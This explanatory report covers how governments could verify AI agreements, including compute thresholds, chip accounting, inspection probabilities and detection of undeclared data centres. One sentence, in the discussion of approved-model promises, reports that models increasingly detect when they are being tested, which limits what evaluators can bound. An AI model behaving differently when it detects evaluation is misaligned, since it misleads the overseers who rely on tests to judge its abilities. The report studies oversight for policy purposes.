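# How governments can verify one another's AI activity, submit to verification, and keep their policies adjustable

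## What it means for states to verify each other's AI activity

Verification means finding out whether another state is keeping an agreement. Governments have verified weapons agreements for decades by photographing missile bases from satellites and sending inspectors into chemical plants. Since about 2023, a small number of researchers have asked whether governments could do the same for artificial intelligence. With verification, two rivals could agree to cap the size of the AI systems they build, for example, or to test each new system for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses the word for any process that lets states assess each other's compliance, including routine reporting as well as inspection.

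The state that checks is the verifier, and the state that tries to show its compliance is the prover, two terms the field borrows from computer security. In a mutual agreement, each government is both. The prover will often answer for companies as well as its own agencies. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect governments to bind the private firms on their territory as part of the agreement.

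A state can verify another's AI activity unilaterally, by satellite or through its intelligence services, or cooperatively, with the other state's consent. Cooperative verification includes inspections, monitoring equipment and declarations, which are formal statements of the chips, sites or projects that an agreement covers. How much cooperation states need depends on how much the other side can hide. The naval powers of the early twentieth century limited their fleets without inspections, because nobody thought a country could build warships in secret. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on unilateral means to verify their nuclear agreements until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. For AI, Harack and colleagues conclude that unilateral methods will not be enough to check whether states follow rules on AI development. A satellite image shows the rough size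 of a data centre but almost nothing about what its computers are calculating.

### Why a state may refuse a limit that it wants

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two governments that each choose whether to pause the development of more capable AI or carry on with it. The payoffs in one version of the game are these:

| | State B pauses | State B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **State A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
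| **State A advances** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

In the calculation behind these numbers, survival is worth 1 to each state and sole control of the technology is worth another 4. The states split that 4 equally if they make the same choice. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause therefore gives each state 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while a state that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

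If State B pauses, State A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, though both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is why a government can sincerely want a limit and still refuse to sign one.

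Verification reduces the expected payoff from cheating. If A catches B cheating in time, A restarts its own programme and B gets only 1.0, the payoff from an open race. With a 32% chance of timely detection, B's expected payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, the same as from complying. That threshold is surprisingly low, but it applies only to deterrence. As Gan points out, a state that cheats anyway at that level of monitoring still succeeds 68% of the time, and a government worried about its own survival will probably want much better odds. The threat to restart must also be believable, and it is here because racing gives the betrayed state 1.0, while waiting gives it 0.6.

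The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values put on survival and control. The result depends mostly on how the payoffs are ordered, and people disagree about the order. If governments believed that even a lone advance carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, and the other inputs stayed the same, a secret advance would have a lower payoff than a mutual pause. A state that trusted its rival to pause would then have no reason to cheat. It would still do badly if it paused while the rival advanced, so it would still want to verify that the rival had paused. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats the crux as whether a better chance of winning the race outweighs the added risk of disaster.

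States sometimes sign agreements that they cannot check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But they did not accept the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the verification problem, which took decades. Harack and colleagues think that AI's potential strategic value would push governments towards insisting on verification, and that seems right for any limit strict enough to matter.

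### How companies build and run AI

Three inputs go into an AI model: data, such as text; algorithms, the code that turns the data into a working model; and compute, the specialised chips and the calculations they perform. Development begins with training, when the chips process enormous amounts of data to create the model. Developers then modify the model, which is called fine-tuning. Much of fine-tuning now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. Running the finished model to do work is called inference.

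These activities differ widely in scale. According to Harack and colleagues, creating one of the largest models in 2025 took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a copy of a published model could modify it and run it a little on consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. Most proposals therefore leave small users alone. Baker and colleagues' proposal covers only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. That many chips are kept in data centres, which provide power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. A single project can still be spread across several sites.

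Discussions of limits often measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, gives the report's estimate that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At 40% of that peak, 30,000 of these chips would need a little over three months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

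The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures capacity rather than work done. The research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for example, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The conversion is rough because real performance depends on the task. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.

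### Why verification goes through the chips

A verifier could in principle track any of the three inputs, but nearly everyone who has studied the problem chooses compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that advanced AI cannot do without compute, that large amounts of it are easy to spot, that governments can deny access to it, and that engineers can measure it. The supply of compute is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

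Data and algorithms have almost none of these properties. A state could show inspectors a dataset, but it would struggle to prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Algorithms are even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes algorithmic secrets as often being small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and an engineer can memorize one and take it elsewhere. Electricity is at least measurable, but it has so many other uses that total consumption reveals little about AI activity.

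The hardest part of verification is showing that a state has no secret AI programme, because inspectors can't search every building. Chips are finite, so counting them limits how large such a programme could be. If the verifier knows that a state has acquired a million chips, and inspectors can account for the work of 950,000, then a hidden project has at most 50,000 to use. This limit fails if the state has made or smuggled chips that nobody counted. Consumer graphics cards also weaken it, because the best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. An accounting scheme therefore has to confirm that declared chips are doing what their owner says and look for undeclared ones.

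### What makes AI harder to check than missiles

The INF Treaty allowed the Soviet Union to keep the SS-25 missile, which looked from the outside just like the banned SS-20. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The reading was enough to show whether a missile was allowed, because the treaty banned the object itself.

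Whether an AI chip is legal depends only on what it is used for, and it can be used for almost anything. Google and Meta use such chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see, cloud companies rent them to whoever pays, and an army could use the same hardware to plan strikes. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), in its own qualitative rating of arms control cases, rates civilian and military AI as inseparable. It rates nuclear technology as at least partly separable because outsiders can observe some uranium enrichment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI chips resemble nuclear material in being expensive, countable and dependent on a narrow supply chain. But chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border cannot pick up smuggled ones.

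Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built the nuclear weapons of the Cold War. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A government that promises another state access to data centres is mostly promising access to private property. Epoch AI also reports that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so the owner often cannot say much about the work running on them. Those two and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would therefore have to sort through a lot of ordinary commercial work, including customers' confidential information.

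Verification is also difficult because models can be copied. Treaty inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed and know it is gone, but watching a model being deleted doesn't show whether other copies exist. Rules about which models a company may create avoid this problem. Harack and colleagues also emphasize creation over later use, but for a different reason. They expect agreements about the sources of power to be more stable than agreements about its uses, particularly while nobody knows how powerful AI will become.

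Compute is also an imperfect proxy for capability, which is what governments worry about. The relation between the two changes as better methods get more from the same chips and as developers shift effort between stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many developers now improve results by using more compute at inference, when the model is answering. A limit that counted only the initial training run would miss these gains, along with those from reinforcement learning.

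Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, stress that AI is digital and that advances come from small laboratories and computing clusters. This describes new algorithms fairly well, but it fits the largest training runs badly because they need industrial-scale facilities. Harack and colleagues therefore argue that AI is far easier to verify than cyber weapons, which a few people can write on cheap computers anywhere. They judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computation but could after about five years of serious effort. Their report also offers a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never accepted significant restraint on an important military technology that had no substitute. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

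### Checking a rival and changing the rules

A government that wants agreements of this kind must be able to check the other side and submit to checks itself, even though the information that proves compliance can also expose its weaknesses. It must also be able to change its rules as companies change their chips and methods, or it will end up limiting something that no longer matters.

Verification is hard to reconcile with adjustable policies. Inspectors do best with a fixed promise about something measurable, and the equipment they rely on may take years to design and install. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts a threshold on training compute as a proxy because the better goal, restricting dangerous systems, is hard to specify with today's understanding of AI safety. Such a proxy will need adjusting. But if a state may lawfully raise its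 own limit next month, its promise gives a rival little assurance, and a verifier cannot easily tell an honest revision from the first step of a breakout. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, concedes that convincing others of one's good intentions may require giving up more flexibility than some parties will accept.

Under fixed rules, inspectors have less time to catch a violation the longer a pause lasts, even if both sides have complied until then. In Gan's model, the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, so a trailing state that cheats later needs less time to catch up with the leader. It would need 12 months if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough when the two governments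 sign, but too slow a year later.

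## Choosing a promise that can be checked and a standard of proof

Governments usually start from an aim that inspectors can't check, such as keeping AI under human control. Negotiators have to turn it into a limit on what a state may do with some object, such as a chip, a building or a weapon. Both sides also need to know what evidence would show that the state is complying, and how much of it is enough.

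### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is narrower. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish would break the first promise but probably not the second.

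The Chinese account also differs. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but they do not mention military use. Trump himself said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

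In an earlier, narrower pledge, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to have their governments work out how to implement and verify that pledge. Six months later CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the leaders' October 2025 meeting had led to no further talks on AI and recommended handing the nuclear question to working-level experts.

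Those experts would need to agree on their vocabulary. American and Chinese specialists have met unofficially since 2019 under the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), one product of those meetings, consists of two parallel lists, one for each side. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that the Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term the American list did not include.

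An inspector could check almost nothing in the Shenzhen understanding. Nobody has defined a major military operation. An officer who approves 500 computer-generated targets in an hour is "involved", though perhaps not in the way Xi or Trump intended. A strike ordered by a person looks the same from outside as one ordered by software. The understanding may still influence what each military builds, but neither government could show that the other had broken it.

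### Three promises about chips

Promises about compute are easier to write. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set number of FLOP and let the other side monitor it. Each state thereby promises that it has no undeclared training run above that threshold. The evidence would come from chip inventories and from tamper-evident records that data-centre operators would have to keep. Such an agreement would give each side warning of what the other is building, without capping it. Daley thinks this weaker bargain is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last.

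The promise is hard to check because it covers a whole country, including buildings inspectors don't know about. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors can account for 950,000 of a state's million H100s. The other 50,000, running at 40% of their peak speed, could finish a run of that size in about 58 days. To be confident that a hidden run would take at least a year, inspectors would have to reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about 7,900, or 0.8% of the stock. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the limit would be about 790. Negotiators therefore need to consider how accurately inspectors can count chips when they choose a threshold.

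They also have to define what counts as one training run. Daley asks how the rules should add up training that a developer spreads across several firms or countries. A developer could also stop training a model just under the threshold and continue somewhere else, so a model's total should probably include all the compute that went into any earlier model it was built from.

A state could instead promise that certain chips only run inference. Inspectors would not have to search for these chips, because they would already have a list of them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that software could help distinguish training from inference by a chip's power draw and memory use. But a state could keep this promise and still use the chips to develop AI. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model while it attempts tasks, which is inference.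 The owner could do that part on the declared chips and send the results to undeclared ones that update the model. The promise would therefore have to cover what leaves the site as well as what happens inside it. Inference can also contribute to AI development directly, if the model is good enough to design experiments and write the code for them.

A third possible promise is that a data centre will serve only a model that independent testers have evaluated. Inspectors could identify the model by a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes its exact contents without revealing them. The chips would then have to prove that the model they are running matches the string. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leans towards a list of approved models over a list of banned ones, because it is hard to show that an unfamiliar model lacks a forbidden ability. The closest precedent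 is copy protection on digital films and music, which has a poor record.

Companies also update their models often, and every update changes the string, so either testers must evaluate each new version or the agreement must specify which changes are too small to matter. Even then, an evaluated model may not be safe, because models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and evaluators cannot yet put an upper bound on what a model can do. A verifier could therefore be certain that the approved model was running and still be wrong about its abilities.

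The promises about inference and evaluated models are easier to check than a promise about undeclared training because they apply only to declared chips. For the same reason, neither would reassure a government that mainly fears a secret project.

### Which kinds of agreement states can verify

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families. They rate at least one example from each family twice, first as if states implemented it immediately (the paper dates from July 2025) and then as if states implemented it after five years of serious work on verification.

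| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work together towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
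| Regulate | Rules on data centre computation | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" are that the sending state must accept the risk that whatever it hands over will be misused. Pooling works better because members of a joint institution can usually see how it uses their contributions. The European Coal and Steel Community worked this way in industries that were very important to its members' security.

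These ratings are judgements, but they rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The team assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work. A "yes" should therefore hold even if conditions turn out to be fairly bad.

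The agreements that states could already verify restrain them least. Two governments could exchange research on AI risks tomorrow, but neither would learn from this whether the other was training a forbidden model. Rules on data centre computation are the only entry that moves from "no" to "yes", so work on verification seems likely to achieve the most there. Harack and colleagues' scheme for verifying these rules requires purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have checked and trust. The five years start only when serious work on this begins.

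### Human control of weapons

Weapons get the worst rating for both technical and political reasons. Inspectors can leave equipment in a data centre because it stays in one place, but a drone moves around, may be out of contact for hours, and may not come back. Whether AI controls it depends on its software, which a technician can replace after an inspection. The political problem is probably worse, because the code that would show who decides to fire could also reveal how the weapon finds its targets and how an enemy might fool it. Harack and colleagues expect rules on weapons to remain politically difficult even with the best methods available.

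As a partial remedy, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed inspecting only the subsystems that AI must not control, which it calls "verification zones". In an armed drone, for example, AI might be allowed to fly the aircraft and recognize objects but not to release a missile. The release mechanism would be the zone. Inspectors would examine its software to make sure that no AI inside or outside it could give the command to fire, but they would not need to examine the navigation and sensor software. They could also look for AI chips in the aircraft and trace which subsystems those chips control.

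To detect later changes, inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code and compare it with the fingerprint of the code they find on the next visit. CSET also suggests attaching a monitor that picks up the faint radiation that electronics give off as they run, since altered code should produce a different pattern.

With this method, negotiators could rewrite part of the Shenzhen understanding as a claim that the listed types of armed drone cannot release a weapon unless a person operates the release control. That claim has an object, a limit and evidence, but it is much narrower than what Bessent described. The person at the control may simply accept whatever the targeting software recommends, and the inspected aircraft may differ from the rest of the fleet. If officers in a headquarters rely on AI advice to decide whether to launch a major operation, there is no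 release mechanism to examine. For the Lima pledge, the zone would be the nuclear launch system itself, which each government would be extremely reluctant to open to the other. CSET says more research is needed to establish whether its mechanisms are technically viable and practical in operation.

### Limits on research

An agreement that limits chips may also have to limit research, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the chips it has. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher, lists 28 ways to verify or support such restrictions, though Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be. He deliberately leaves open which research governments would prohibit, and the difficulty of verification depends heavily on that choice. Inspectors could fairly easily look for any new training at a declared site, but to enforce a ban on certain kinds of experiment,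 they would have to understand what each experiment was for.

Research can also use very little compute. According to an analysis that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents and around 10^21 FLOP to develop, which is one hundred-thousandth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP training run. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

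But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually want far more chips. If it used a large monitored data centre, inspectors reviewing the training code there could notice an undeclared method. A team with a large secret data centre would never face that review, which is why Scher's paper treats secret data centres as the hardest part of the problem.

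For finding covert projects, Scher has most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared laboratories, Scher favours automated review of code and of what models are doing at inference, with human inspectors involved only when the software flags something.

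A research ban is easier to verify while research depends on people. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and inspectors could interview those most likely to break the ban. As AI takes over the work, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it. Closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring scientists. Still, a government would be unwise to rely on a research ban without a limit on compute, because the projects that matter most could continue in uninspected buildings.

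### Three inspections or seven

Even a well-worded promise leaves some doubt about whether the other side is keeping it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev proposed three a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

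To see what was at stake in the difference, suppose that each inspection has a 30% chance of finding a violation and that the inspections are independent of one another. The chance that a single inspection misses is 0.7, and the chance that *n* inspections all miss is 0.7 multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

If each inspection independently has a 30% chance of detecting a violation, three inspections have a 66% chance of detecting it at least once, and seven have a 92% chance. The 30% is only an illustration. This calculation fits a hidden data centre, which inspectors might miss in March and find in June, better than it fits a bomb test, which is over in an instant.

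Either government could have used this formula to defend its number. A cheat has a 34% chance of escaping three inspections and an 8% chance of escaping seven, so the Soviet offer would have made undetected cheating about four times as likely. But the fourth inspection raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points and the seventh by less than 4, while each one gives a foreign team roughly the same opportunity to spy. Reaching a 99% chance of detection would take 13 inspections.

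Three inspections would more than meet the 32% standard for deterrence in Gan's model, if they came in time. A government worried about its own survival would probably consider seven reasonable.

The main concern is the assumption that inspections succeed or fail independently of one another. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the cheat has hidden its site so well that this kind of inspection would never find it. Three inspections then have a 49% chance of finding the site, seven have a 69% chance, and further inspections can never raise the chance above 75%. As the chance approaches that limit, the verifier gains more from a different kind of evidence, such as an informant, than from another inspection.

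### False alarms and late discoveries

Inspectors can also accuse a state that has done nothing wrong. If each inspection of an honest state carries a 5% chance of a false accusation, the chance of at least one is 14% after three inspections and 30% after seven.

False accusations make cheating harder to deter. Suppose that in Gan's model an accusation always leads the other side to restart its programme. If a state that keeps its promise has a 30% chance of being falsely accused, it gets 2.5 only 70% of the time and 1.0 otherwise, for an average of 2.05. Cheating must then be worth less too, so the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 52%.

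The problem gets worse when software monitors many computations, because few of them will be violations. Suppose it checks 1,000 declared training runs a year, two of which break the rules, and it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. On average it will flag 1.8 violations and about 20 honest runs, so any one alarm has about an 8% chance of being real. If a second, independent check has the same error rates, a run that fails both has about an 80% chance of being a violation. But only 81% of violations will fail both checks, because a cheat needs to get past just one. It makes sense to treat the first alarm as a reason to ask for records, and to save accusations for cases where other evidence supports them.

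Daley points out that if inspectors find a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they have provided information but not a warning. If the seven inspections are spread evenly over a year, a three-month training run would overlap with one or two of them, so the chance of catching it in progress is 30% or 51%, compared with 92% across all seven. With three inspections a year, the run would overlap with one at most, and the chance would be zero if it fell between two. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. Such monitoring works at declared sites, but at a hidden site the delay depends on how soon someone finds the site.

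How quickly the verifier must act depends on the promise. A large training run takes months, but an attack that software launches by itself could be over in minutes, too fast for any inspector to interrupt. For the Shenzhen understanding, useful evidence would therefore have to come from the weapons' design before anyone used them, as in CSET's scheme.

### Who decides how much is enough

Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that what counts as adequate depends on more than the quality of monitoring. As Daley presents her argument, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions. Experts know the smallest violation their instruments can reliably find, and they can measure false-alarm rates and estimate what evasion would cost. But politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley applies this to the 1963 test-ban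 talks, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and neither number came from a seismologist.

The test-ban debate also showed how people could use uncertainty to argue for the result they wanted. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This works, but how much it mattered in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and call the treaty unverifiable. Supporters could emphasise how difficult the method would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it. Daley expects the same fight over compute thresholds. Some objections will identify real defects, while others will be attempts to kill the agreement, presented as technical concerns.

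There is a good case for giving more weight to the instruments. Harack and colleagues credit new methods of verifying missiles with widening the political options late in the Cold War and eventually making the INF Treaty possible. The inspection arithmetic also supports this view. If better equipment had raised the chance of detection per visit from 30% to 60%, three inspections would have given a 94% chance of detection. That is slightly higher than the chance from Washington's seven inspections at the lower rate, so the Americans could have accepted Khrushchev's three without lowering their standard.

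That works only if the standard of proof stays the same. If senators responded to the better equipment by demanding 99%, the United States would need six inspections, and the two governments would be arguing again. Daley adds that better analysis also lets inspectors infer more secrets from the same data. The host may then restrict access, which brings back the doubt that the better instruments were meant to remove. The INF Treaty doesn't clearly show that the instruments made the difference either, because Mikhail Gorbachev had by then accepted inspections on Soviet soil of a kind that earlier leaders had refused.

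Gallagher seems right that somebody has to choose the number, and that the choice can't be left to instruments. But good instruments make it far easier. For most rules on AI, the instruments are still so poor that improving them would matter more than any argument over the standard.

Negotiators can make the standard harder to change by writing it down early. Daley lists what it should cover for a compute threshold, including how large an undeclared run the system must detect, with what probability and how quickly. For example, the standard might require a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its start, with no more than one false accusation in five years. A cheat with 50,000 hidden chips could finish that run in 58 days, so detection within 30 would still leave some time to respond. Daley also wants both sides to agree on what a cheat could plausibly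 do and then test the system against it, so that any demand for more access has to be based on a test result. Opponents could still reject the agreement, but they would have to say which numbers they wanted to change.

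## Finding data centres the other state has not declared

Inspectors won't visit a secret data centre unless they have a reason to suspect it, so the search starts with traces the other state left unintentionally. Large data centres leave many, because they use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. The equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat usually stands outdoors.

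### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group maps AI data centres from mostly public sources, says that cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish data centres from warehouses and factories. Analysts can also estimate a site's size from its fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model used these details to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the capacity in the building's permit. Where there was other evidence of a site's power, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the figure from that evidence, although Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those cases. Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Analysts once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site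 for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of power for its computers. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that one building there was running, partly because coloured smears from its cooling fans on the image indicated that the fans were turning.

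But Huawei had disclosed information about this site, and a secret one would be much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one. In one of its case studies, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows that builders had not finished the foundations. Commercial images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $140 million. A government with its own satellites would not pay that price, but it would still have to examine the images.

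Thermal images may help, because a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night. The company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can make out heat sources about 3.5 metres across. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that satellites will rarely be able to tell an AI data centre from one that stores files or runs websites.

### Records, shipments and informants

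*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods partly by how much cooperation each needs. The table follows this approach and adds chip sales.

| Source | What it can reveal | Whose cooperation the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and power equipment | Nobody's |
| Images from aircraft or drones | The same things in finer detail | The other state's, for access to its airspace |
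| Electricity records | Large, steady consumption | The other state's utilities |
| Chip sales and shipments | Who bought chips, and how many | Manufacturers and the countries they ship through |
| Permits and company documents | Addresses, generators, building plans | Nobody's, if they are public |
| Intelligence sources and whistleblowers | Whatever the people involved know | That of individuals, who may be risking prison |
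| Vibration sensors | Machinery underground | Usually the other state's, for access near the site |

Aircraft are useful if the other state lets them into its airspace. In 2025 a chartered flight over xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis photographed 35 gas turbines, though the company had permits for only 15. China would not let an American plane do the same over Inner Mongolia.

Electricity records can narrow the search for undeclared data centres. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data centre's consumption hardly changes. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, so this pattern alone does not identify a data centre. The US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher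 and colleagues, points out that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more readily.

Documents help most in countries that publish them. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permits show the number and power of the generators. China could learn a lot from these permits, while the United States would find far fewer such records in China. Baker and colleagues add that data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips, so suppliers' records could also point to a hidden site. Similarly, the draft treaty argues that secret government projects will probably have obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point.

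The draft treaty combines these sources and uses inspections to resolve the remaining doubts. Suppose sales records show a company buying 40,000 H100s, but its declared sites hold only 25,000. Satellite images show cooling towers beside an undeclared building, and the local utility reports that the building draws a steady 15 MW, about what the missing 15,000 chips would need. The sales records could mislead because the company might have resold the chips, and the images could mislead because the building might be a chemical plant. Since these possible errors are unrelated, the agreement between the records and the images is much stronger evidence than a second photograph, and it would justify asking for an inspection. A whistleblower could also corroborate the evidence, if the law protects people who come forward.

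### The 10-megawatt limit

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: preventing prohibited use of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for international agreements by task and found that the proposals concentrate on chips already under monitoring. They also examined how small a facility could be before each task became infeasible, and found that as facilities shrank, finding undeclared chips became infeasible first. Detection was fairly reliable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 10 MW, and got much worse below that.

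Cooling is the main reason large data centres are easier to find than small ones. A 10,000-chip site can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a 2,000-square-metre building with a row of them looks odd. A 1,000-chip site can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

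There are also far more small buildings to check. A 2023 estimate was that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 MW. That is probably too low, but the number is still small enough to investigate them one at a time. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW, enough to power about 100 chips, was 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of American businesses have electrical loads of that size.

The 10 MW figure comes from a test of software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. The software identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well under 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. In their view, it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but not that it is impossible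 below that, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

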